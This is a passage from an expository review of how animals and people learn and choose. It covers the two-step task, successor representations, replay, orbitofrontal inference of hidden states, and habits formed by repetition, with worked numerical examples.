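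Miller and colleagues gave rats a simpler version of the game, which they played by poking their noses into ports. The rat first chose one of two ports, and each choice made a particular outcome port available 80% of the time. The rat had no choice at the second step. One outcome port gave water 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these chances swapped at unpredictable moments. The rats behaved like planners with some tendency to repeat their choices, and adding a model-free learner to the formula did not improve its fit.

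A planner in this game learns the values of the outcome ports from experience and computes the values of the choice ports from them. Neurons that help the rat choose should therefore follow the values of the choice ports, and neurons that help it learn should follow the values of the outcome ports. The researchers made 477 recordings of single neurons or small clusters in the OFC of six rats. Of these, 36% followed the value of the outcome port the rat had reached, and 13% followed the value of the port it had chosen. Only 7% followed the difference in value between the two choice ports, which the rat would need to decide between them.

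In nine other rats, the researchers silenced the OFC with light. When they silenced it while the rat was at the outcome port, the rat's next choice showed less sign of planning (p = 0.0007). Silencing it between the end of the outcome and the next choice had no clear effect (p = 0.64).

Silencing the OFC during an outcome didn't measurably change how that outcome affected the next choice, but it weakened the influence of the two outcomes before it. A simplified learning rule shows how this could happen:

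new value = 0.6 × old value + 0.4 × reward

Suppose the old value of a port is 0.8 after a good run or 0.2 after a bad one. A drink, counted as 1, changes these to 0.88 and 0.52. The remaining gap of 0.36 comes from the rat's earlier experience. Now suppose silencing cuts the weight on the old value from 0.6 to 0.2, and an average guess of 0.5 gets the other 0.4. The drink counts for as much as before, but the new values are 0.76 and 0.64, a gap of only 0.12.

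Miller and colleagues conclude that the rat OFC supplies expected values to a learning process elsewhere in the brain and plays little or no direct part in the choice. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the claim by Jones and colleagues that the OFC supports inferred but not cached values, because the value of an outcome port is a stored estimate built from past rewards. It is also hard to reconcile with experiments in which silencing the OFC during a test or an economic choice caused a deficit.

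Miller and colleagues suggest that the results can be reconciled if the OFC helps to revise what an animal is inclined to do whenever new information arrives. This might happen just after the outcome in the two-step game, and after the options appear in an economic choice. The idea is plausible, but it makes learning and choosing much harder to tell apart. The rats also worked only for fixed-size drops of water, so the neurons may have represented the expected water and not its value.

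### Single neurons in monkeys

Miranda, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning*, recorded 661 neurons in two macaques playing a version of the game closer to the human one. Of these, 240 were in the anterior cingulate cortex, 187 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (on the upper side of the frontal lobe), 115 in the caudate nucleus and 119 in the putamen. The monkeys' choices reflected both kinds of value, but mostly model-based value.

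In the anterior cingulate cortex, 30% of neurons followed the model-based values of the first-step options but not the model-free values, compared with 23% in the caudate, 24% in the putamen and 19% in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Up to 10% would be expected by chance. Another 18% of anterior cingulate neurons followed both kinds of value, compared with 4 to 8% in the other regions. Model-based values therefore appeared in all four regions, but the anterior cingulate cortex represented them most strongly.

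Neurons in the caudate showed a more specific sign of planning. After a common transition, they on average represented the value of the chosen option more positively than that of the rejected one. After a rare transition this reversed, and firing rose with the value of the rejected option and fell with the value of the chosen one. A rare transition takes the monkey to the place where the rejected option usually leads, so the reversal makes sense if the caudate uses the structure of the game. If the neurons represented only a cached value of the chosen option, their response to it would not be expected to change sign.

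Neurons in both the caudate and the putamen also fired more when the current reward was large, and less when the previous reward had been large. A prediction error has this pattern, because a large previous reward raises expectations. Miranda and colleagues call this a model-free signal, but they also point out that a planner and a cached-value learner make the same error at the end of the round, when only the reward is left to come. The signal therefore doesn't show that the monkeys had cached values for the first-step options.

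### A habit that looks like planning

The game was meant to test whether a player uses the links between the two steps. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) showed that a player could make much the same choices without using those links to look ahead.

Imagine a rat that treats the last outcome as a signal for what to do next, much as it might treat a light or a tone. It learns four rules:

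- After a reward on pink, choose A.
- After a reward on blue, choose B.
- After no reward on pink, choose B.
- After no reward on blue, choose A.

If this rat chooses A, lands on blue and gets a reward, it switches to B, as a planner would. It does this without considering where A and B lead, because it has learned over many rounds that B tends to be rewarded after a reward on blue. It could learn this with ordinary cached values.

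Such a rat remembers only the last round, whereas outcomes from several rounds back still influence a planner. Miller and colleagues found that longer influence in their rats. But Akam and colleagues also simulated a player that gradually works out which screen is currently better and has a fixed habit for each case. This player attaches stored responses to an inferred state of the world, and past outcomes have a fading influence on it, as they do on a planner. In simulations, detailed model fitting could distinguish this player from a planner, but only if the researcher included models of both. Miranda and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated model-free strategy might explain their monkeys' apparently model-based signals.

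Akam and colleagues found another problem in versions simplified for animals, where one screen is much better than the other for a while. A simulated player with purely cached values seemed to take the transition into account. When the player already had a strong preference, it usually chose the better option, which more often produces a common transition with a reward or a rare transition without one. The player tended to repeat its choice after these rounds because of its earlier preference. The false effect disappeared when the researchers accounted for whether each choice had been the better one. In the original game, the effect was too small to matter.

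A newer version for mice makes planning harder to imitate. In *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, the researchers occasionally reversed the links between the steps, so that A began to lead mainly to blue. The rule "after a reward on blue, choose B" then becomes wrong, but a planner can update its model. The researchers reported that inhibiting the anterior cingulate cortex impaired the mice's use of the links but not of the rewards, so the region seems to matter for planning.

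Planning brings no advantage in the original game. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, the best planner won 55.7% of rounds and the best cached-value learner won 55.8%, and *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also reports no advantage. A low w may therefore mean that a person has sensibly saved the effort. In the simplified version with larger differences between options, the planner won 64.9% of the time and the cached-value learner won 59.4%, so a low w there would be easier to interpret as a failure to plan.

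### A misunderstood game that looks like habit

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a player who plans carefully but with a wrong idea of the game can appear to use cached values. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argue that this explains much of the apparent influence of cached values in people.

*Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* began as a study of habits. In the first data, rewards had negative effects that neither model-free nor model-based learning could explain, and the researchers concluded that participants must have misunderstood the task. So they replaced the abstract instructions with a story. In one version, players were musicians who travelled by magic carpet to one of two mountains and played for genies living in lamps. The story gave a physical reason for each event, including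 the rare transitions. With these instructions, people's choices were mainly model-based, with little if any sign of simple model-free learning.

A misunderstanding of the task could look like a cached value. Suppose someone believes that A is a lucky symbol that improves the chance of winning on either screen. If they choose A, land on blue and win, they have a reason to choose A again. That choice comes from a model, but the formula would count it as evidence for cached values. Hare and Feher da Silva showed with simulations that planners with wrong models can look like a mixture of the two learners.

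The argument explains why a change in wording had such a large effect, but the experiments were small, with 24 people in the carpet version. When another team gave the carpet story to 59 people, winning still made them more likely to repeat their first choice, whether the transition was common or rare. Only six of them failed the questions about the rules, and excluding those six made no meaningful difference. The instructions seem to increase planning, but they may not remove this effect of winning.

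The same team tested another 59 people with each symbol kept on one side of the screen, so that choosing it always required the same movement. The effect of winning was somewhat larger in this group (p = 0.039 in a one-sided test), as expected if part of the effect came from links between symbols and movements. But the estimates of w hardly differed, so this is only modest support. It also doesn't show that the links contain a value, since Thorndike's law would predict the same effect.

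The idea that players misunderstand the game is also hard to refute. Researchers can invent a wrong belief to fit almost any pattern of choices, and people who answer questions about the rules correctly may still play by a hunch. Testing the idea requires independent evidence of what a player believes, or a prediction about how the pattern should change when the belief changes. One such prediction is that clearer instructions will change how people play, and it has only partly held up.

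### What w measures

A high w is reasonable evidence that the links between the steps affect a person's choices, if the analysis has dealt with the false effects that Akam and colleagues describe. The meaning of a low w is much less clear. It could reflect cached values, a wrong model, or a decision not to bother planning.

Since w is the weight of planning relative to cached values, a low w can mean either weak planning or strong cached values. If β is 5 and w is 0.4, planning has a strength of 5 × 0.4 = 2 and cached values have a strength of 5 × 0.6 = 3. Either halving the strength of planning to 1 or doubling the strength of cached values to 6 would lower w to 0.25. Researchers who compare patients with healthy people therefore need to estimate the two strengths separately.

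We also should not treat 1 − w as a measure of habit. Gillan and colleagues reported in 2015 that the model-free influence on people's choices in this game was unrelated to whether they kept responding for a devalued outcome. In the same year, Economides and colleagues found that extended training made people's choices more model-based. Both findings fit poorly with the idea that the model-free part of the formula represents the kind of habit that long training is supposed to produce.

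The formula itself may also be wrong. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) used a language model to write and improve formulas for data from 548 players, then tested the results on players whose data had not been used in the search. On a score where lower is better, a purely model-free formula scored 258, the hybrid, which adds planning, scored 255, and the formulas found by the search averaged about 221. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the hybrid, since they used a simplified version of it, but the search still improved the score much more than adding planning did.

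Some of the behaviour that the hybrid model doesn't explain may be curiosity. In *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task*, Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the choices of 23 people who had heard the carpet story. A family of models in which players sometimes pick a symbol to learn how good it is fitted about 90% of the players better than the hybrid did. These models failed to predict how quickly people made their first choice, so they are incomplete too. But if people do explore in this way, the hybrid will count some of their exploratory choices as planning or as the use of cached values, and its estimate of w will be inaccurate.

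Finally, like a devaluation test, w does not show whether the brain works out the values when the options appear or revises stored ones beforehand. In Miranda and colleagues' monkeys, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex and caudate reflected the model-based values more than half a second before the first two options appeared. The monkeys knew which options were coming, so they may have done at least some of the computation in advance.

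## Values that are partly stored: changed rewards, changed routes and hidden states

The hybrid formula for the two-step game averages two complete values, one cached and one inferred. A brain could also store part of a single value in advance and work out the rest when a choice comes up. In 2017 Momennejad and colleagues looked for this kind of mixture in people.

### Changed rewards and changed routes

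In each of 20 short games, 58 people watched two sequences of images that led to different amounts of money. With numbers for the images, the sequences were:

- 1 → 3 → 5 → $10
- 2 → 4 → 6 → $1

People learned that it was better to start at 1. The next part of the game always began in the middle, at 3 or 4. In some games the experimenters swapped the rewards, so that 5 brought $1 and 6 brought $10. In others they swapped the routes, so that 3 led to 6 and 4 led to 5. Either change made 2 the better place to start, but people did not see 1 or 2 again until the test, when they rated which they preferred.

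Someone who relies on cached values should fail after either change, because they have had no experience since then that would correct the values of 1 and 2. Someone who stores each link separately and follows the links during the test should pass after either change. According to *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024), researchers had traditionally treated success after either change as a sign of model-based learning.

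A third learner would pass only when the rewards change. It stores a successor representation, an idea that Dayan introduced in 1993. For each situation s, the brain stores how often it can expect to visit every other situation s′ from there, with each visit shrunk by γ for every step of delay. These expected visits are M(s, s′). It also stores the reward found in each situation, R(s′), and multiplies the two when it needs a value:

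V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

Let γ be 0.9. A person starting at image 1 expects 0.9 discounted visits to image 3 and 0.81 to image 5. A person starting at image 2 expects 0.9 to image 4 and 0.81 to image 6. The value of image 1 is therefore 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, and the value of image 2 is 0.81 × 1 = 0.81.

If the rewards change, the person learns that R(5) is now 1 and R(6) is 10. The expected visits are still correct, so the same multiplication gives 0.81 for image 1 and 8.1 for image 2. If the routes change, the person learns to expect 6 after 3, and the value of 3 falls from 9 to 0.9. But the expected visits from image 1 still include 0.81 visits to 5, so the value of image 1 stays at 8.1. The person would still prefer image 1, despite knowing that it leads to 3 and that 3 now has a low value.

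| What the brain stores | Rewards change | Routes change |
|---|---|---|
| A cached value for each situation | Fails | Fails |
| Expected visits and rewards | Passes | Fails |
| Single links and rewards | Passes | Passes |

This scheme is attractive because it avoids tree search. The brain can also learn M with the temporal-difference rule, using errors in predicted visits instead of errors in predicted reward. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* argues that seemingly model-based choices may therefore come from the same kind of learning as cached values. This would make it less surprising that extra dopamine made people's choices in the two-step game more model-based.

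Much of the earlier evidence for inference also fits a successor representation. A rat exploring a maze without food can learn which places follow which, and then has to learn only R once food appears. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) applies the successor representation to this kind of learning. Devaluation fits too, if illness lowers the R of eating a pellet.

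Sensory preconditioning is harder for a simple successor representation to explain. In the experiment by Hart and colleagues, rats responded to sound A, and responded less after the pellets were devalued. A simple successor representation can't explain both findings, however the brain treats the pellets. If the brain counts them as a reward that belongs to sound B, A gains value as soon as B does, but making the rat ill after it eats pellets in another place wouldn't change the reward stored for B. If the brain treats eating pellets as a separate situation, illness lowers the value of that situation, but A's expected visits don't include it because the rat hasn't heard A since B began to lead to food, so A would gain no value from the pellets.

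### What people did

Momennejad and colleagues found that preferences shifted towards image 2 more after the rewards changed than after the routes changed (p < 0.01), as a successor representation predicts. A simple mixture of cached and fully inferred values doesn't predict this, because neither kind of value would shift more after one change than after the other.

But people also adjusted to changed routes much more than in control games where nothing had changed (p < 0.001). Each kind of change shifted preferences by 1.2 to 1.3 standard deviations more than no change did, while the gap between changed rewards and changed routes was only about 0.4 standard deviations. A successor representation might explain that gap, but something else must have produced most of the adjustment to changed routes. People also took longer to answer after a route changed, perhaps because they were following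 the links one at a time.

People may simply learn new rewards faster than new links. To address this objection, the researchers ran a second experiment in which people chose their way through the rooms of a castle. In one condition, only the rewards changed, but this altered which choice was best in the middle room.

Suppose image 3 offers a choice between image 5, worth $10, and image 7, worth nothing, and then image 7 becomes worth $30. The value of starting at image 1 should rise from 8.1 to 24.3. A successor representation still gives 8.1, because its expected visits were learned when the person always chose image 5. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review, reports that people did about as poorly after this kind of change as after a change of route, and significantly worse than after an ordinary change of reward. Slow learning of new links can't explain this result, because the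 links hadn't changed.

Momennejad and colleagues described their data with a weighted average of a successor representation and full inference. *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) offers an alternative in which the brain also tracks how uncertain its predictions are and how closely they vary together, much as in Gershman's theory of dopamine. When state 3 turns out to lead to state 6, the prediction for state 1 can change too, because it has always varied with the prediction for state 3. In simulations, a learner of this kind partly adjusted to changed routes without replanning the whole route.

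A value computed from a successor representation meets the definition of an inferred value, but the expected state visits used to compute it can be out of date, just as a cached value can. Whether the value looks cached or inferred depends on what the experimenter changes.

### Retraining the cache during a rest

A brain could also pass both tests while choosing from cached values alone, if it used a model to correct those values before the test. In 1990 Richard Sutton proposed Dyna, a design for artificial agents that works this way. The agent makes every choice from cached values. Between real events, it picks a situation and an action from memory, uses its model to simulate what would follow, and updates the cached value as if the event had happened. Neuroscientists use the term "replay" for the brain's reactivation of past experience.

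When the person has just learned that 3 leads to $1 and 4 leads to $10, the cached values of images 1 and 2 are still 10 and 1, ignoring discounting. When the brain replays the step from 1 to 3, the prediction error is 0 + 1 − 10 = −9, and with a learning rate of 0.2 the value of 1 falls to 8.2. Replaying the step from 2 to 4 raises the value of 2 to 2.8. After four replays of each step, the value of 2 is 6.3 and the value of 1 is 4.7. At the test the person only has to compare two cached values, although those values came from a model and not from real rewards.

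In *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, Gershman, Markman and Otto (2014) designed a game to detect such retraining. On a black screen, students chose between A, which led to a green screen, and B, which led to a blue one. After learning these links, they made choices on the black screen alone, where A paid 2 cents and B paid 1. They then made choices on the green screen, which paid 1 or 2 cents, and the blue screen, which paid 10 or 25. Finally, they returned to the black screen and made ten choices without seeing what they earned.

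In this last part, only the black screen paid. A planner who understood this would keep choosing A, and so would someone whose cached values came only from real rewards. But if the students' brains had replayed the step from B to the blue screen, B's cached value would include the blue screen's large rewards. The students would then switch to B, even though it paid less.

Many of them did switch. In the first experiment, with 119 students, choices of B rose from 12% to 56% among students who did not have to count tones while learning about the green and blue screens, and from 11% to 41% among those who did (p = 0.05 for the difference between the groups). Counting tones also made students worse at learning those rewards, but this may not explain the smaller rise. In a second experiment, more practice on these screens removed the effect of counting on later choices of B, even though students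 who counted still learned the rewards less well.

The most direct evidence for replay came from a third experiment, in which all 106 students had to count tones. Some then sat quietly for three minutes listening to a Prokofiev piano piece. They chose B 54% of the time, compared with 40% for those who went straight to the test (p < 0.05). The break gave them no new information about the game, so they must have used it to process what they already knew.

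In two final experiments, counting tones during the test made no significant difference to how much students switched (p = 0.76 and p = 0.64). If they had been planning at that point, the extra task should have interfered. In a Bayesian analysis, these results were four to five times as likely if counting had no effect as under the alternative the researchers considered. This is moderate evidence that the students had settled on their preferences beforehand.

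The students may have reached those preferences by conscious thought, though. Someone listening to Prokofiev could think "B leads to the quarters" and decide to pick B next time. The student would still have made the inference before the choice, but would have stored a decision, not necessarily a new value for B. Gershman and colleagues say that other versions of model-based and model-free learning could probably reproduce their results.

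### Does replay in the brain change later choices?

In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018) used brain scans to look for replay. The first step of each game used images from one category, such as faces, and the second step used another, such as scenes. After people learned about new rewards at the second step, the researchers measured how closely their resting brain activity resembled activity for the first category. People who showed a closer resemblance were better at changing their first-step choices later. Activity in the hippocampus and the anterior cingulate cortex during these rests also rose when the new rewards called for a change of plan.

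This fits Dyna well, but the method identifies a category, not a sequence of events. A person might think about faces during a rest because they are already reconsidering a first-step choice, so the replay could be a result of replanning as well as a cause.

Eldar, Lièvre and colleagues (2020) recorded the magnetic fields of people's brains during a decision task. People who adjusted flexibly to changes replayed more during the task itself, and this replay was associated with new plans for the replayed paths. Less flexible people replayed more during rests, and they replayed paths they had preferred before.

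The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the effect of replay depends on its content. Replaying the step from 1 to 3 corrects an outdated value only if the brain also uses what it has just learned about 3. Replaying a previously preferred option with its old reward would leave the value unchanged. Eldar and colleagues suggest that replay at rest stores a decision in advance, which reduces later planning but makes behaviour less flexible.

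Replay may also serve purposes other than choice. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) had people keep track of two separate environments that alternated at random, and distinguished replay related to planning from replay related to preserving memories (*Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*). Evidence of replay alone therefore does not show that the brain is retraining its values.

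If the brain does retrain its values in this way, a value is inferred during the rest period and cached by the time of the choice, so whether it counts as cached or inferred depends on when one asks. Mediated learning in sensory preconditioning raises the same difficulty.

### A cached value for a situation the animal has to infer

In the examples so far, the person or animal has always known which situation it was in, but often it can't tell just by looking. In a classic reversal experiment, a monkey finds food on the left for many trials and then only on the right, with no visible sign of which rule applies.

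If the monkey has a single cached value for each side, it has to unlearn its preference after every reversal. But it could treat the two rules as two situations, each with its own cached values, much as monkeys seemed to do when choosing familiar images for juice. Once it has learned both sets, one disappointing trial is enough to make it switch, without any change to the stored values.

Wilson, Takahashi and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex as a Cognitive Map of Task Space*, proposed that the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) identifies the current situation, especially when doing so requires memory or inference. Other regions then use this information to learn and look up values. Without the OFC, an animal could still learn values, but only for situations it can tell apart with its senses.

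The theory can explain the results of a 1969 alternation experiment. Monkeys waited five seconds between trials and found food only at the option they had not chosen last time. Intact monkeys reached about 90% correct, while monkeys with OFC lesions were still at chance after 2,000 trials. For an animal with no record of its last choice, each option has food half the time, so the two cached values are equal. In a separate 1972 study, Miller and Orbach found that animals with OFC lesions could learn to alternate without a delay.

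Reversal learning supports the idea less than it did when Wilson and colleagues wrote. Their main example is a 1969 lesion experiment, but when Rudebeck and colleagues destroyed monkeys' OFC cells with a toxin, the monkeys still learned reversals normally. Silencing the OFC did slow reversals in *Distinct roles of monkey OFC-subcortical pathways in adaptive behavior*, so the region may contribute to the task in an intact brain even if monkeys can eventually learn reversals without it.

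Better evidence comes from dopamine neurons in rats with OFC damage on one side of the brain. The rats collected juice from two wells, and the delay or amount at each well changed every 60 trials. At one of these changes, the wells swapped their long and short delays. In rats without the damage, dopamine neurons fired more to the juice that now came early at first than they did once the rats had learned the change. The damaged rats showed no such difference (p = 0.74).

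According to Wilson and colleagues, the damaged side of the brain could not distinguish between waiting at the left well and waiting at the right. Early juice would then come about half the time both before and after the change, so the change would not make it more surprising. When the average reward across both wells improved, the neurons did fire more, and this extra firing faded with learning. The extra firing should not have faded if the damage had removed expected values altogether.

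One result didn't fit at first, because the neurons also responded to a change that left the average the same. The researchers point out that the experimenter had sometimes added an extra drop by hand after this change, which would have raised the average. This explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the data. Repeating the experiment without the extra drop would test it.

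Recordings from the OFC also show that its activity depends on what matters in the task. In one experiment, rats could tell from the smell alone whether to expect a reward, and about 77% of OFC neurons distinguished between smells. In another, rats had to judge whether a smell matched the one before it. Only 15% of neurons distinguished between smells in this task, while 63% signalled a match or a mismatch.

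*Lateral orbitofrontal cortex anticipates choices and integrates prior with current information* (2017) reports that OFC neurons in rats also carried information about combinations of past events that were relevant to the next choice. Their activity began to indicate that choice before the stimulus appeared. An animal would need this kind of information to identify a hidden situation, but activity that predicts a choice doesn't show that the animal expected a change in reward.

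### Rats that wait for water

In *Neural dynamics in the orbitofrontal cortex reveal cognitive strategies* (2024), Schiereck, Pérez-Rivera and colleagues tested much more directly whether the OFC helps animals infer a hidden situation. The final version appeared in *Neuron* in 2025 as *The orbitofrontal cortex updates beliefs for state inference*. The team trained 349 rats to wait for water. A tone signalled how much water was on offer, from 5 to 80 microlitres. The water came after an unpredictable delay, and on 15 to 25% of trials it never came. A rat could give up at any time and start a new trial, so how long it waited showed how much it valued the offer.

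The offers came in blocks of 40 completed trials. Low blocks offered 5, 10 or 20 microlitres, high blocks offered 20, 40 or 80, and mixed blocks offered all five amounts. The rats got no signal showing which block they were in. Trained rats waited about 10% less time for 20 microlitres in a high block than in a low one, which makes sense because a rat that gives up in a high block is likely to get a better offer next.

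In the model that best explained their behaviour, the rat stores a fixed number, κ, for how rich each kind of block is. It infers which block it is probably in and uses the κ for that block:

waiting time = D × τ × ln[C / (1 − C) × (R − κτ) / (κτ)]

Here R is the worth of the offer, C is the chance that water will come at all, τ is the average delay and D is a scaling factor. The researchers use the logarithm of the amount of water as its worth, so 20 microlitres is worth 4.3. If C is 0.8, τ is 2.5 seconds and D is 1.5, then with invented κs of 0.30 for a low block and 0.38 for a high one, the rat should wait about 11 seconds in the low block and 10 in the high one.

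The model infers the block using Bayes' rule, which *A Probability Distribution over Latent Causes, in the Orbitofrontal Cortex* (Chan, Niv and Norman) describes as the statistically optimal way to work out a hidden cause. Suppose a rat thinks a low block and a mixed block are equally likely, and hears the tone for 20 microlitres. That offer has a 1/3 chance in a low block and a 1/5 chance in a mixed one, so the probability of a low block rises from 50% to 62.5%. An offer of 40 microlitres would reduce it to zero.

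Trained rats behaved as if they made this inference. After the first offer that was impossible in the previous block, they waited equally long whether that block had been high or low. Beginners adjusted gradually, as they would if they compared each offer only with the rewards of the last several dozen trials. The researchers recorded 10,605 neurons in 42 rats and found the same contrast in the OFC. In trained rats, a slowly changing pattern of activity shifted abruptly after the first offer that ruled out the previous block, but not before it. In beginners, the pattern did not shift abruptly.

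The other areas the team recorded, including part of the visual cortex, also carried information about the block. The motor cortex responded specially to telltale offers, perhaps because the rats moved differently after them, but the visual and olfactory areas did not.

The team then silenced the lateral OFC and some neighbouring tissue in nine trained rats. The difference in waiting between high and low blocks shrank (p = 0.008). It was undetectable in trials 15 to 20 of a block but had returned by trials 35 to 40. Neuroscience News' *Brain's Hidden Inference Engine Revealed* overstates this by saying that the ability vanished. The rats were slower to work out which block they were in, and the model reproduced this when it sometimes failed to carry its updated belief over to the next trial. Making the stored κs more alike did not reproduce all the effects, so the stored values were probably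 intact.

The rats also didn't go back to the beginners' strategy, since their waiting in mixed blocks still did not depend on the size of recent rewards. Mice reacted differently in Vertechi and colleagues' *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task*, where they had to infer which of two places currently held a reward. Silencing the OFC made them rely directly on what they had just experienced, while silencing the anterior cingulate cortex impaired their performance without this change of strategy. The mice may have had a simpler strategy ready to use, or the silencing may have disrupted their inference more completely.

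Inference can also come after the reward. *Retrospective model based inference guides model free credit assignment* examines cases in which people learn only later what caused an outcome, then use that knowledge to decide which cached value to change.

In all these cases, asking whether a value is cached or inferred combines two questions, how the animal knows what situation it is in and how it knows what that situation is worth. A trained rat infers the block and looks up the κ that goes with it. If the OFC identifies hidden situations, a lesion there could disrupt even choices that depend entirely on cached values, because the animal would look up the value for the wrong situation. Jones and colleagues' claim that the OFC supports inferred but not cached values would then hold only when the animal can see or hear which situation it is in.

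## Choosing without values: repeated actions in mice and the case against value in the brain

In all the schemes so far, an animal has some estimate, stored or worked out, of how good an option is when it chooses. But it may not need one, because it could follow a policy, a learned tendency to take certain actions in certain situations. A rat with a policy of pressing the lever in a particular box will press it even if its brain has no record of how good pressing is.

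### Habits from repetition

Alongside the law of effect, Thorndike proposed a law of exercise. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* describes it as stating that people tend to repeat their earlier actions regardless of reward. In 2019 Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed a similar theory of habits in *Habits without values*. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* sets out the usual model-free theory, in which a habit depends on the cached value of an action. In the 2019 theory, reward matters only because it gets the animal to perform the action in the first place, and repeating the action then makes it a habit.

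Their evidence came from a computer simulation, not living animals, as The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) explained. In a book chapter, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues point out that Thorndike and William James also thought that repetition produces habits, so the model-free theory is the one that departs from the older idea.

A simplified rule shows how this could work. Let H, a number between 0 and 1, be how strongly a situation predicts an action. Let a be 1 if the animal takes the action and 0 if it does something else:

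H ← H + α(a − H)

This is the rule for cached values with the action in place of the reward. If H starts at 0.5 and α is 0.2, the first press produces an error of 0.5 and raises H to 0.6. After ten presses in a row H is about 0.95, and the next press produces an error of only 0.05. Reward doesn't appear in the formula, so spoiling the pellets doesn't change H.

Besides the effect of overtraining, the rule could explain why rats with two actions for two foods stay sensitive to devaluation. A rat that divides its time equally between two levers in the same box takes each action about half the time, so H stays near 0.5 for both. The failed attempts to produce habits in people are harder to explain, because each signal in those tasks called for the same response every time. Still, *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* reports that how often people had made a choice influenced their later choices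 regardless of reward, though reward had a larger effect.

### Dopamine and unexpected actions

If the brain uses such a rule, it should contain a signal for the difference between the action an animal takes and the action predicted from the situation. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), Greenstreet and colleagues looked for this signal in mice. A mouse poked its nose into a central port and heard a burst of overlapping tones. If most of the tones were low, it could get water from a port on one side, and if most were high, from a port on the other.

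The researchers focused on the tail of the striatum, its rear part. They destroyed this area in eleven mice before training, and these mice learned more slowly than ten controls and never became as accurate. Killing only the dopamine neurons that project there had a similar effect.

They then measured dopamine release. In the tail, dopamine rose when a mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site and hardly responded to the water, whereas dopamine in the ventral striatum responded strongly to the water. The movement signal in the tail shrank as the mice learned (p = 0.006 in nine mice), as expected if the sounds had come to predict the turns. It was also smaller when a mouse had made the same turn after the same sound on the previous trial. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the signal grew again (p = 0.01 in six mice), although the movement was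 familiar. Larger or smaller drinks than expected made no significant difference.

To test whether this dopamine drives learning, the researchers triggered its release on one side of the brain when a mouse was about to leave the central port, on trials where the sound called for a turn to the opposite side. Over the session, the mice became biased towards turning to that opposite side. The stimulation didn't bias their choice that way on the trial itself, and they neither sought out nor avoided a place where they received it, so it seems to have caused learning without being pleasant or unpleasant.

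Stimulating the ventral striatum at the same moment had no effect. But in a separate test of free choice, stimulating the ventral striatum drew the mice towards the port paired with stimulation, while stimulating the tail of the striatum did not. This is close to the double dissociation that Bell and Bultitude recommend, and it makes it unlikely that the results differed only because one kind of stimulation was stronger.

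A system that only strengthens repetition can't learn the task. In the team's simulations, a learner with only this system began by going left and right equally often and continued to do so. A learner driven by reward mastered the task, and one with both systems mastered it faster. The results in mice fit the simulations. Silencing neurons in the tail made no significant difference early in training, but it consistently affected choices once the mice were more than 65% correct. The mice apparently learned from reward which way to turn, and the tail then took over the choices they were already making.

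This is strong evidence for a teaching signal that doesn't depend on reward. It is less clear that the signal explains the habits seen in devaluation experiments. Greenstreet and colleagues argue from models that such habits should survive devaluation. In rats these habits depend on the dorsolateral striatum, and *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* found that dopamine there most closely resembled errors in predicting the values of actions. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum also responds to threats such as puffs of air, as Greenstreet and colleagues saw in their own mice. They suggest that separate groups of dopamine neurons may carry the two signals.

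### Hayden and Niv's argument

Habits are the easiest case for choosing without values. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) extend the argument to choices between goods such as apples and oranges. They accept that the brain can compute values when it has to, for instance to decide between two very similar options, but argue that it doesn't normally choose this way.

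They use "value" to mean a number on a common scale, as in economics, that must belong to the item itself and not depend on what else is on offer. In the formulas used so far, this is the reward r or the outcome's worth w(o), not V, which adds up future rewards, so the argument is not aimed directly at cached values.

The idea of such a scale is often traced to Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 solution to a puzzle about a coin game. The game pays $1 if the first toss is heads, $2 if the first heads comes on the second toss, $4 if it comes on the third, and so on. Each of the infinitely many possible outcomes adds 50 cents to the average payout, so the average is infinite, yet people won't pay even $10 to play. Bernoulli proposed that the worth of money grows with the logarithm of the amount. Ignoring the money a player already has, this makes the game worth as much as a guaranteed $2. Hayden and Niv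 object that to fit people's actual choices in this way, the worth of money must level off so quickly that the same curve doesn't fit other decisions.

Economists often treat value as a convenient way to describe choices. Milton Friedman compared economic agents to a billiards player who makes excellent shots as if he were using geometry, though he doesn't know any. Neuroscientists went further and looked for values in the brain, which raises the problem of how to measure them.

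Experimenters infer value from choices, but choices also reflect attention, a tendency to press the same button again, and what the person chose a moment ago. If value can change with every recent event, so that an apple has a different value just after an orange, then it can explain any choice and adds nothing to a description of the events and choices themselves. Different ways of measuring value also disagree, as the preference reversals in gambling show.

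Even if an experimenter found neurons whose activity followed value perfectly, showing that they represent value and not just preference would require a case where the two differ. No such case can be found if preference is the only measure of value. Stimulating the neurons doesn't avoid the problem. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* reports that electric current changed which juice monkeys chose, and interprets this as a change in the juices' values, but preference alone could have changed.

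The argument is persuasive against treating every correlation with choice as a value, but it goes too far as a case against value in general. Scientists often infer something they can't observe from its effects, and the inference becomes more secure when it predicts new effects. For example, a value measured in one set of choices can predict choices between new pairs. Hayden and Niv agree that values could be tested through such properties, including whether they add together.

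### Choosing by rules of thumb

People can also choose between complicated options without giving each one a number. For example, someone choosing between two flats might take the cheaper one if the rents differ by more than $100, and the larger one otherwise.

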